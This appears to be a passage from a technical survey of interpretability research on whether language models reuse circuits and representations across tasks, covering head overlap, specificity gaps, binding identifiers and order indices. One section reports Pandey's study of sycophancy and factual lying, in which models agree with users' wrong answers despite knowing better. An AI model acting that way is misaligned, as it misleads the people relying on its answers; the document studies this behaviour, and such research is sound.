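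The correct outputs for copying and echoing are identical until the last symbol, so a copying circuit gets nearly all of an echo right even if it has nothing to do with echoing. To avoid mistaking this for overlap, the researchers scored each circuit twice, once on the whole output and once only at positions where the two edits require different symbols. However, their model learned only string edits, so they had no unrelated task for comparison.

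### Sycophancy, lying and a stricter test

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses both stricter statistics and unrelated tasks. It compares sycophancy with what Pandey calls factual lying in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, the model sees a user's right or wrong answer to a trivia question and must say whether it is correct. In the factual lying prompts, the model must say whether a statement is true or false. The two sets use different questions, so shared subject matter cannot explain an overlap.

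Pandey measured how much each head's average output changes between the right and wrong versions of a prompt, and kept the top *K* heads for each behaviour, where *K* is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Two random sets of this size would share about one head, whatever the size of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the behaviours share 13 of their top 15 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.76. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction of the top *K* ranges from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

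To rule out overlap that arises merely because both behaviours depend on the same layers, Pandey used a layer-stratified permutation test:

1. Count the heads that appear in both top-*K* sets.
2. Shuffle the labels of the heads within each layer, so that each layer keeps the same number of selected heads.
3. Count the shared heads again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times, and note how often the count reaches the real one.

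The test gave *p* < 0.0001 for all eight models, which is the lowest bound that 10,000 shuffles can establish. Pandey also varied *K* from 5 to 50 in ten models, and the overlap remained significant against uniform random draws in every case.

But a significant overlap is weak evidence of a particular link between two tasks, because tasks with little in common can also overlap significantly. When Pandey replaced the lying prompts with ones that required no judgement of correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5. That is still significant, since two random sets of 15 heads would share five or more only about twice in a thousand draws. Comparisons with sentiment and topic tasks also gave four to seven times the overlap expected by chance. The evidence that sycophancy and lying have something particular in common is therefore how far their overlap of 13 heads exceeds the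 5 found with the control prompts, rather than the 1 expected by chance.

Multiples of chance are also hard to compare between models because the largest possible multiple, *N*/*K*, is about 14 in Gemma-2-2B and 71 in Llama-3.1-70B. An overlap of 12 times chance in the smaller model means that 87% of the top heads are the same, while 56 times chance in the larger one means 79%.

The ranking measures how much a head's output changes, not how much the head affects the answer. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching instead, the two tasks still shared 10 and 11 of their top 15 heads in two small models, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging facts (69% before, 70% after). This fits Pandey's conclusion that the heads control deference to the user, but it shows that only one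 of the two behaviours depends on them. The causal evidence for both behaviours comes from path patching, where the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between the two tasks.

Counting shared heads does not show whether they write in the same direction. Agreement with opinions, where there is no fact to get wrong, uses many of the same heads, but they write in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness (the cosine is below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and lying).

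The overlap count also doesn't capture changes between versions of a model. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights and newer post-training, while the number of heads it shares with lying fell from 57 to 51. Each count compares two tasks within one version, so the counts don't establish that the same heads persisted.

### The specificity gap

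Li and Subramani systematically compared circuits across six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. To check that the results didn't depend on one way of finding circuits, they used both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one that follows special rules for passing credit back through the layers.

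Their main procedure has four steps:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score every unit of the model and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits.
3. Set the circuit's outputs to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.
4. Compare the damage to the circuit's own task with the damage that other tasks' circuits do to it.

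Write Δ(*A*, *B*) for the drop in accuracy on task *A* when the researchers ablate task *B*'s circuit. The specificity gap for task *A* is

gap(*A*) = Δ(*A*, *A*) − average of Δ(*A*, *B*) over all other tasks *B*

A gap of 30 points means that, on average, ablating a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 30 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit does. A gap near zero means that both ablations lower accuracy by about the same amount. The researchers ran the procedure once with heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. The last column of the table gives the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, a measure of how consistent the circuits are.

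| Units | Method | Average specificity gap | Median consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, a model uses much the same circuit for every example of a task, but removing another task's circuit harms performance nearly as much as removing the task's own. For most tasks, ablating the circuits still did more damage than ablating random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Testing only whether a circuit is necessary can therefore be misleading, since a circuit can pass because the whole model depends on its components.

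Neurons show the reverse pattern. Their circuits are specific, but very few neurons recur from one example to the next, so a task's circuit leaves out most of what the model uses on any given example. IOI is an exception to this specificity, since removing its neuron circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation gave a similar contrast, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

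Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to test whether sparse features in Gemma 2 2B are both specific and consistent. Sparse features are directions in a model's activations, extracted by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder with the aim that each represents one concept. The average gap was 28.3% of a task's baseline accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons. Consistency was somewhat better, at 17.3% against 9.4% for neurons, mainly because it rose from 4% to 41% on addition. Feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits. For IOI, the researchers concluded that the features common to most examples represent the sentence template, while those that pick out the name vary from sentence to sentence.

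Addition is also the exception at the level of heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the components that appear in every example's circuit, then split each pair of task circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each task. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared core did the most damage, and ablating the parts exclusive to a task hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For addition, ablating the exclusive part removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So a circuit of whole heads and MLP blocks can be specific to a task, and this test can detect that specificity.

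### Two methods, one task

Overlap depends more on the attribution method than on the task. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. The two methods' scores for the same example are only weakly correlated (0.36).

Circuits from two different papers may therefore overlap little only because the methods differ, and circuits found with one method may overlap heavily because it tends to select certain components, such as MLP blocks in the case of EAP-IG. Anyone comparing tasks should use the same method and cut-off throughout, then repeat the comparison with a second method. If the pair of interest overlaps more than unrelated pairs do under both methods, the overlap is less likely to come from the method.

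### Comparing connections instead of components

A circuit also includes connections, and two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares circuits as sets of connections and finds much less overlap. It tests whether language models separate the form of language from its use, as some neuroscientists believe the brain does. The formal tasks include subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of invented words. The functional tasks include IOI, Colored Objects, greater-than, capitals and entity tracking (recalling which object a box contains).

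In each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers used EAP-IG to rank connections and kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. Average circuit size ranged from 0.71% of all connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for Colored Objects. This difference in size limits the Jaccard index, which would be only about 0.24 even if the smaller circuit lay wholly inside the larger.

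The median Jaccard index between tasks was 0.11. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are nearly the same task, reached 0.43. Pairs drawn from IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking averaged 0.27, so the similarity that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium also appears in larger models, though more weakly by this measure. Almost every pair of tasks, even verb agreement and capitals, overlapped significantly more than random circuits would, so the useful comparison is between pairs, as in Pandey's study.

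Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, and nearly all the connections common to every task ran between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone" and conclude that it drives most of the overlap. When they excluded it, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median Jaccard index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, and the same pairs of tasks remained the most similar. The backbone accounts for many of the connections the circuits share, but the other connections overlap nearly as much in proportion to their number.

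Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness by running one task's circuit on another task. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which task supplied the circuit. This measure separated formal tasks from functional ones, which the overlap of connections had not done. The group of IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking was much less clear by this measure. These three tasks share more connections than most tasks do, but that doesn't mean a circuit for one can perform another task in the group.

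### How far the challenge reaches comparisons of heads

The 78% figure counts only attention heads, so findings driven by MLP blocks may not apply to it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks, even though MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks dominate the circuits so heavily that high overlap was almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its per-example circuits have 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22. Removing that many blocks is also likely to disable the model on every task, so any specificity gap would be small.

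The published averages for Llama-3.2-3B allow a rough estimate of the overlap in heads alone. The IOI circuit has about 60 components (39 heads and 21 MLP blocks) and shares 28 of them, on average, with another task's circuit. Between 14 and 21 of the shared components must be MLP blocks, since 14 MLP blocks are common to all tasks and the IOI circuit has only 21. That leaves 7 to 14 shared heads. The other circuits have about 38 heads each, so the Jaccard index for heads alone is roughly between 0.10 and 0.22, lower than the 0.31 for all components. Chance would produce about two shared heads, so the estimated overlap is three to six times the chance level, close to what Pandey found for sentiment and topic.

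The greater-than and capitals circuits in GPT-2 Medium allow a more direct comparison. Counting only heads, the overlap coefficient with the IOI circuit is 0.33 for greater-than (three of nine heads), 0.57 for capitals (four of seven) and 0.89 for Colored Objects. One more or one fewer shared head would change either of the first two figures by more than 0.1. Even so, Colored Objects clearly overlaps with IOI more than the other two tasks do, which supports a closer relation between Colored Objects and IOI.

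In the Gemma models, the RelP circuits contain more heads than the EAP-IG circuits, and their average specificity gap is 13 or 14 points, compared with about 1 for EAP-IG. But in the Llama and Qwen models, where heads make up roughly half to four-fifths of most RelP circuits, the gap stays within about a point of zero, so a larger share of heads is not enough to make a circuit specific. These circuits still contain MLP blocks, whose removal may account for most of the damage. A cleaner test of whether the shared heads are specific would ablate only the heads of each circuit. For IOI and Colored Objects, that means removing the 25 shared heads and measuring how much performance drops on greater-than, capitals and other unrelated tasks.

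### General-purpose components as a finding

Low specificity is a fault only if each task should have its own circuit. Li and Subramani suggest that training may instead favour operations that serve many behaviours, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and that this may help models handle new tasks. If so, the shared core deserves study in its own right.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks share three heads. Head 4.10 sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it does little. Head 15.18 attends from the last position to the relevant content in several of the tasks, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. Head 9.21 attends to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. Heads 15.18 and 9.21 look like useful general-purpose components, but this evidence is preliminary because it comes from 16 prompts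 per task and from attention patterns without interventions.

The reply is good, but it changes the claim. If mover heads do copying in many tasks, the fact that IOI and Colored Objects share them is not evidence of a special relation between the two. Showing such a relation would require that the two tasks share more components than unrelated tasks do, and that the shared components interact in the same way in both. The repair experiment showed the second of these for part of the circuit.

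The specificity gap needs careful interpretation for the same reason. It averages over all other tasks, related or not, so two tasks that share a mechanism lower each other's gap. For example, even the neuron circuits for the easy and hard sets of ARC overlap, so ablating either circuit should damage performance on both sets. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers should therefore report the damage for each pair of tasks separately. They have good evidence of one if removing a circuit harms the related task about as much as its own and leaves unrelated tasks largely intact.

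## Testing for binding identifiers

A language model's activations may encode a piece of information the same way in two tasks, and counting the attention heads that the tasks share can miss this. Researchers can test for a shared encoding without knowing which components write or read it. The best-known example is the encoding that models use to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity.

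### The binding problem

Suppose a prompt reads "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." To name the city where Bob lives, a model must connect Bob with Thailand and then recall that Thailand's capital is Bangkok. The model learned the capital in training and can retrieve that fact from its weights, but Bob's country appears only in the prompt, so the model must represent that pairing in its activations. Storing the two names and two countries is not enough, because a prompt that put Alice in Thailand and Bob in France would contain the same four items. The binding problem is how to represent which entity goes with which attribute when a text mentions several of each.

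Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use binding identifiers, abstract tags that mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Give each pair a tag that depends on neither the entity nor the attribute. The tags can be numbered *k* = 0, 1, and so on.
2. At the tokens of entity *k*, encode the entity together with tag *k*.
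3. At the tokens of attribute *k*, encode the attribute together with tag *k*.
4. To answer a question about an entity, retrieve the attribute whose tag matches.

In the example, Alice and France carry tag 0, while Bob and Thailand carry tag 1. Nothing at the token "France" refers directly to Alice. Feng and Steinhardt derived predictions from this account and tested them mainly on LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, using 100 prompts like the Alice and Bob example for each test.

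### Swapping and moving activations

The first prediction, factorizability, is that the activations at an attribute's token contain the attribute, its tag, and nothing else that affects the answer. To test this, the researchers run the model on a second prompt, say with Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan. They then copy the activations at "Italy" over those at "France" in the original prompt, at every layer, and keep the rest of the context at its stored values. Both countries come first in their prompts, so both should carry tag 0. The model should now place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok.

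The model's answers followed this pattern. If the activations at "Italy" had encoded "where Carol lives", the model would not have placed Alice in Italy. When the researchers replaced the first person as well as the first country, the model answered questions about the new person with the new country's capital. For questions about the original person, whose activations were now gone, it gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

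A model could also pair items by their position in the text, for instance by looking for the country closest to a name. Position independence is the prediction that moving the activations, tags included, leaves the answers unchanged. This is easy to test in LLaMA models because they use rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside each attention head instead of adding it to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation itself.

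Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two people's activations until they had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. If the model retrieved answers by position, each swap would have reversed them. Swapping the people changed almost nothing, and swapping the countries had a small, gradual effect. A country became a more likely answer as it moved later in the text, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent text and correct for it by subtracting each candidate's median log probability across questions, which doesn't require knowing the right pairings. The accuracies below include this correction.

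This test shows that the model doesn't look up the country by its apparent position. But the test changes positions only after the model has processed the context, so the tag could still encode that Alice came first.

### Adding and subtracting tags

The simplest way to attach a tag would be to add it. If *a* is an attribute and *e* an entity, the hypothesis is that their activations with tag *k* are

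Γ_A(*a*, *k*) = f_A(*a*) + b_A(*k*)

Γ_E(*e*, *k*) = f_E(*e*) + b_E(*k*)

Here f_A(*a*) and f_E(*e*) encode the content, such as "France" or "Alice", and b_A(*k*) and b_E(*k*) are the tags. The two tags for a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

The activations contain only the sums, so researchers can't read off the tags directly. They can, however, estimate the difference between two tags, because the content cancels when the same attribute appears with each:

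Δ_A(*k*) = Γ_A(*a*, *k*) − Γ_A(*a*, 0) = b_A(*k*) − b_A(0)

Feng and Steinhardt took the activations of attribute *k* in one random prompt, subtracted those of attribute 0 in another, and averaged over 500 samples. Any country can appear in either place, so the countries average out, leaving the systematic difference between the places. They estimated Δ_E(*k*) for entities in the same way.

These difference vectors allow a more precise intervention than copying whole activations. In the example, adding Δ_A(1) to the activations at "France" changes its tag from 0 to 1, and subtracting it at "Thailand" changes its tag from 1 to 0. This swaps the countries' tags without changing their content. Alice's tag now matches Thailand's, so the model should answer "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob. Swapping the people's tags with Δ_E(1) instead should have the same effect, and swapping both the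 countries' and the people's tags should restore the original pairs.

The table gives the accuracy of the answers, scored against the original pairs. "Alice" stands for the first person in each prompt and "Bob" for the second.

| Intervention | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
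| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors at the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors at the people | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors at both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two candidate answers, so a model with no information about the pairs would get 0.50. A score near zero therefore means that the model consistently ranks the other person's city higher, not that the intervention has broken its ability to answer.

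Exchanging both kinds of tag is the most informative test. It changes twice as many activations as exchanging one kind, yet accuracy returns almost to its original level, as expected if only the match between tags matters. The random vectors are as long as the difference vectors, so the size of the change cannot explain the reversal. But they are a fairly weak control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to carry much information that the model uses.

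The altered tags also affect longer chains of reasoning. In another test, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour someone from the context likes. LLaMA-65B answered 73% of questions about the first person correctly and 79% about the second. After the researchers exchanged the countries' tags, accuracy fell to 25% and 28%. A perfect exchange of the two people's answers would give 27% and 21%, so the model almost always used the new pairs. When the researchers exchanged both kinds of tag, accuracy recovered to 71% and 77%.

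Feng and Steinhardt also tried statements that bind three items, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". They held one item fixed, asked about another and had the model supply the third. In all six arrangements, swapping either kind of tag reduced accuracy from 100% to between 0% and 3%.

### The space of tags

Tags could be a fixed set of unrelated symbols or points in a continuous space. To test which, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs in a prompt the same tag, which reduced LLaMA-13B's accuracy to chance. They then took new vectors from the plane containing the difference vectors for the second and third pairs in a three-pair prompt, and added them to each pair.

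Accuracy stayed near 50% when the new vectors for the two pairs were close together. It was high when they were far enough apart, even for mixtures of tags that the model would not have produced for these prompts. Vectors beyond the original three tags also worked. The tags therefore seem to occupy a continuous subspace, in which distance determines how well the model can tell two pairs apart.

Difference vectors are enough to exchange tags, but Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* that they don't identify the full subspace or show how an entity's tag relates to its attribute's. Their method, which they applied to the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, looks for directions that restore a lost binding:

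1. Move the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model can only guess.
2. Shift the entities' activations apart along a direction *x* and the attributes' activations apart along a direction *y*.
3. Measure *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability of the correct answers.
4. Compute the matrix of second derivatives, ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F*. Its large entries show which directions restore the binding when combined.

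The leading directions of this matrix define the subspace. Swapping only the part of the activations in this subspace exchanged the pairs. This also worked on prompts with three people, although the researchers had computed the matrix from prompts with two.

### Transfer between tasks

If several tasks use the same tags, difference vectors estimated on one task should work on another. Feng and Steinhardt took prompts with three people and three countries and replaced the differences between the tags with difference vectors from other tasks. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

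| Source of the vectors | Form of the source prompts | Accuracy on countries |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Each sentence gives one person and one country | 88% |
| Parallel lists | One sentence lists all the people, then all the countries | 87% |
| Foods | Each sentence gives one person and a food they like | 80% |
| Shapes | Each sentence gives one shape and its colour | 71% |
| Biographies | Each name comes with a description, usually a sentence long | 47% |
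| Zero vectors | None | 30% |
| Random vectors | None | 31% |

The parallel lists show that the tags don't depend on an entity and its attribute appearing together in their own sentence. The shapes task has no people or countries, yet its vectors recover about 70% of the accuracy lost when the tags are missing (41 of 58 points). Vectors from the biographies recover about 30%. The descriptions in the biographies span many tokens, so a vector estimated at a single token is unlikely to capture the attribute's tag well.

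All these vectors were tested on the countries task, so the table shows transfer in one direction only. The zero and random vectors also don't show how much of the effect is specific to binding. A stricter control would use vectors that distinguish the first item from the second in a text where nothing needs to be paired. If those vectors also restored accuracy, the common code would be a general marker of order.

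The code also carries over to less artificial text. Feng and colleagues used their subspace to build a probe that extracts statements such as "Greg is a nurse" from the activations. They trained it on simple template sentences and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations. The Jaccard index between the extracted and true statements came within 10% of the one they got by prompting the model for the answers.

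Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that transfer is less uniform when each entity has several attributes, such as the country where an object was made and the one where it was designed. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they fitted a regression to predict two numbers from an attribute's activation, one identifying the entity it belongs to and the other identifying the relation that connects them. A few dimensions were enough for this prediction, and the activations formed a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation. Disturbing the activations within this subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

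However, a regression fitted to one kind of text predicted the numbers unevenly in others. The fit improved when the researchers first added a translation vector, the average difference between activations from the two kinds of text. They conclude that the subspace's location differs between contexts by consistent shifts. But they define a separate translation vector for each cell, which would align the average positions even if the two grids had different shapes. A single vector for all cells would be a stronger test.

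This result is compatible with the earlier transfer between tasks, because Feng and Steinhardt transferred differences between tags. Subtracting one tag from another removes any constant shift, so two tasks may arrange their tags in much the same way around different centres.

### Model size

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the intervention across the LLaMA and Pythia model families, leaving out only LLaMA-65B because of the cost. They used three pairs and rotated the tags so that each entity or attribute received the tag of another pair. Larger models' answers followed the new tags more reliably, and every sufficiently large model showed the effect. Larger models can thus be easier to interpret in this respect, although the trend does not show whether their heads are easier to identify.

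### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt found that a model didn't use these tags in one task that requires binding, multiple-choice questions where the answer options come before the item to classify. One prompt lists "C: Negative", "A: Positive" and then a film review, and the model must give the letter for the review's sentiment. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this task, so they used Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

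The researchers took a second prompt with the letters swapped ("A: Negative", then "C: Positive") and copied activations from the ends of its option lines into the original prompt. Copying the activations at the last token of each option word and the whitespace after it was enough to make the model use the second prompt's letters almost every time, even though those tokens were identical in both prompts.

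If the model used binding identifiers, there should be no change here, because "Negative" comes first in both prompts and its activations should contain the same word and the same tag. The activations must instead contain the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. The model has combined the option with its letter at one place in the text, so it doesn't need to match two tags later.

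The comparison is between different models as well as different tasks. But the later study by Feng and colleagues found a binding subspace for people and their attributes in Tulu 2, a successor of similar size, which suggests that training a model to follow instructions doesn't by itself replace tags with direct binding. Language models can therefore use different mechanisms for two tasks that both seem to require binding, and the same model may be capable of both mechanisms.

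### Two bindings on one token

Some sentences require a model to attach two pairs to one word. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) used prompts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here, "food" is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance at supplying the right object, and much larger open-weight models also made frequent errors. Most models were almost perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even with the shared word, so they may bind entities more flexibly, but the only evidence for this is their accuracy.

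In Qwen3-32B, the tokens describing one character also contain information about the previous character, in a largely separate set of directions. A probe can read this information, but the model doesn't use it to answer simple questions about who has which trait. Bogdan and Lindsey found that patching a character's own tokens changed the answer, while patching the next character's tokens didn't. The model did use the same information to work out who came next in a list. Finding a binding with a probe is therefore not evidence that the model uses it in a given task, which is why the interventions on tags are necessary.

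### A shared code without named heads

The transfer between tasks is evidence of reuse, but not of reuse in the strict sense, where one component contributes causally to both tasks. Feng and Steinhardt changed the residual stream at all layers at once and did not identify any individual heads, so different heads could be reading the same tags in different tasks. They speculate that certain heads compare tags, since attention works by matching queries with keys. To establish reuse of components, researchers would have to find those heads in one task, as others have done for entity tracking in Llama-7B, and then ablate them in the other.

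A shared code has some advantages over circuit overlap as evidence of reuse. It doesn't depend on a cut-off for which heads belong to a circuit, and MLP blocks that every task needs cannot inflate it. It also supports the specific prediction that a vector measured in one task should change which answer the model gives in another. Circuit overlap predicts only that removing the shared part will damage performance on both tasks.

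Researchers have reported similar codes for other kinds of information. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied prompts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, a belief or the past. A small subspace trained to control which colour the model reports for one of these settings also controlled the reported colour for the others, far better than a random subspace did. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that models that process images bind features to objects using spatial indices that don't depend on content, and traced binding errors to failures of these indices.

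### What makes tags emerge

The same tags could appear in many models because of the transformer architecture or because of the training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training small networks from scratch. In their main task, each prompt contains a three-token example of a rule, ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the network must add the third token by the same rule. They estimated a vector for each rule, swapped the two vectors, and measured the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the network then gave the other rule's answer.

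More varied training data produced higher flip rates, from near zero with 200 distinct training examples to 100% with 100,000. In another experiment, the researchers made some tokens appear only as A or only as B during training. Restricting every token this way lowered the flip rate from 98% to almost zero, though accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed near its maximum. The network had learned which tokens go with which role, and with a small vocabulary it failed when the researchers reversed those roles. High accuracy on familiar prompts therefore doesn't show which mechanism a network uses.

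Li and Webb then trained networks on a binding task. In a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network must answer "tall". The actual entities and attributes were arbitrary tokens with new pairings in every sequence. The test for binding identifiers went as follows:

1. Average the activations at the final token over prompts that ask about the first pair, and separately over prompts that ask about the second.
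2. Estimate these two vectors using only half of the entities.
3. On prompts with the other half, subtract the vector for the pair in question and add the other one.
4. Count how often the network now gives the other pair's attribute.

The flip rate was 100%. No test entities were used to estimate the vectors, so the vectors can't work by encoding particular entities. The rate fell to 44% when every token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute in training, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens.

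The transformer in this experiment had the architecture of GPT-2 Small, so a network doesn't need billions of parameters to learn such tags if it is trained on varied binding problems. A network made only of MLP layers also had a flip rate of 100%, so passing this test for a shared code doesn't require attention. In the transformer, patching individual heads at the final token showed that heads 0.3 and 0.6 carry the tag, while the later step of fetching the attribute is spread over heads in layers 2 to 6. How the MLP network carries out these steps is unknown.

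Li and Webb's intervention tests less of the mechanism than Feng and Steinhardt's. It changes the signal at the question, which shows that a signal independent of the particular entity selects one of the pairs, but not that the attributes carry matching tags. In both studies, a pair's tag number is also its place in the order of mention. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models combine order with other signals. To separate them, researchers need prompts in which these signals point to different answers.

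## Testing which signal retrieves a bound entity

When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of two people in a prompt, the model's answers barely changed. Later studies found that models retrieve a bound entity by its place in the text. These results are compatible if "place" means an order index, which marks an item as the first, second or third of its kind, rather than a token's position in the sequence. The order index is part of the activation itself and moves with it, so swapping positions leaves the index intact.

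A binding identifier could therefore just be an order index, or it could be one of several signals that normally lead to the same answer. Two tasks may share one of these signals but not the others, so researchers who claim reuse should specify which signal the model relies on in each task.

### An index of order in the activations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for an order index in Llama-2-7B. Their prompts list seven objects and their boxes, starting with text such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with a phrase such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in the final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the first of these directions arranged the boxes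 by order of mention, regardless of their letters.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this direction by moving the activation for the first box along it in equal steps. In one prompt, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. One step changed the answer for the first box from "coffee" to "stone", two or three steps changed it to "map", and four steps skipped "coat" and changed it to "string". The researchers explain that each index covers a stretch of the direction, so a step of fixed length can end in the same stretch or jump over the next one. Across many prompts, each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list.

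They obtained similar results by measuring the required shift instead of choosing a step length:

*s*ₖ = average of (*Bx*ₖ − *Bx*₀)

*x*₀* = *x*₀ + α*B*ᵀ*s*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the activation of the box in place *k* (counting from zero), *B* projects it onto the leading directions, and α scales the change. The change resembles the earlier difference vectors for tags, but is confined to a small subspace and applied to the box named in the question.

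In ordinary prompts, boxes mentioned later also have later token positions, so Dai and colleagues ran two tests to separate order from token position. In the first, they put filler words such as "I will find out that" before the list. The value along the main direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. In the second, they repeated a fixed sentence about one box until boxes with different places in the order had the same token position, and the boxes still lined up by order. The second test is stronger because filler at the start moves every box by the same amount.

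The index appears even when there is nothing to bind. When the researchers rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes were simply in different places, each object's order value remained strongly correlated with that of its corresponding box. They concluded that the direction mainly encodes order, not the relation between object and box. This fits the possibility that tags transfer between tasks as general markers of order. But the evidence is only correlational, since the researchers didn't test whether vectors from the unpaired text would change any answers.

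Zhou (2026) ran an experiment closer to that test in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*. Zhou measured how the activation at the last token of the prompt changes when the question switches from one fact to another, for example from what Petra eats to what Freya eats, and averaged this change over many prompts to get a vector. When Zhou added the vector to the activation for a question about a new list of four facts, the model gave the intended fact's answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length produced the intended answer in at most 0.01% of cases.

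Vectors from prompts that listed the names without any facts succeeded in at most 3.9% of cases, so the order of the names alone is not enough to produce this retrieval signal. However, these vectors come from the end of the question, where the model has nothing to retrieve if the prompt only lists names. The result therefore doesn't show what the tags on the entities themselves contain.

Zhou also tested whether the index counts people or facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about someone like Carol, the activation was closer to the typical activation for the fact's position than to that for the name's position in 96% to 99% of cases. The index therefore counts facts, at least in these simple lists.

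When each entity has several attributes, a single index is not enough, and the model seems to combine one index for the entity with another for the relation. In their later study of such entities, Dai and colleagues asked questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the model has to infer that the question is about where Jose lives, not where he was born. Shifting the relation's index at "Perm" lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer for the next relation.

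### The lookback mechanism

An index in the question is useful only if the model can match it to something in the context. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, call this matching a lookback. It works as follows:

1. The model creates a reference, such as "second character", at an early token.
2. Attention copies the reference to the token that holds the information needed later. This copy is the address, and the information beside it is the payload.
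3. Attention also copies the reference to a later token, such as the last token of the prompt. This copy is the pointer.
4. At the later token, an attention head forms its query from the pointer. The query matches the key formed from the address, so the head attends to that token and brings the payload forward.

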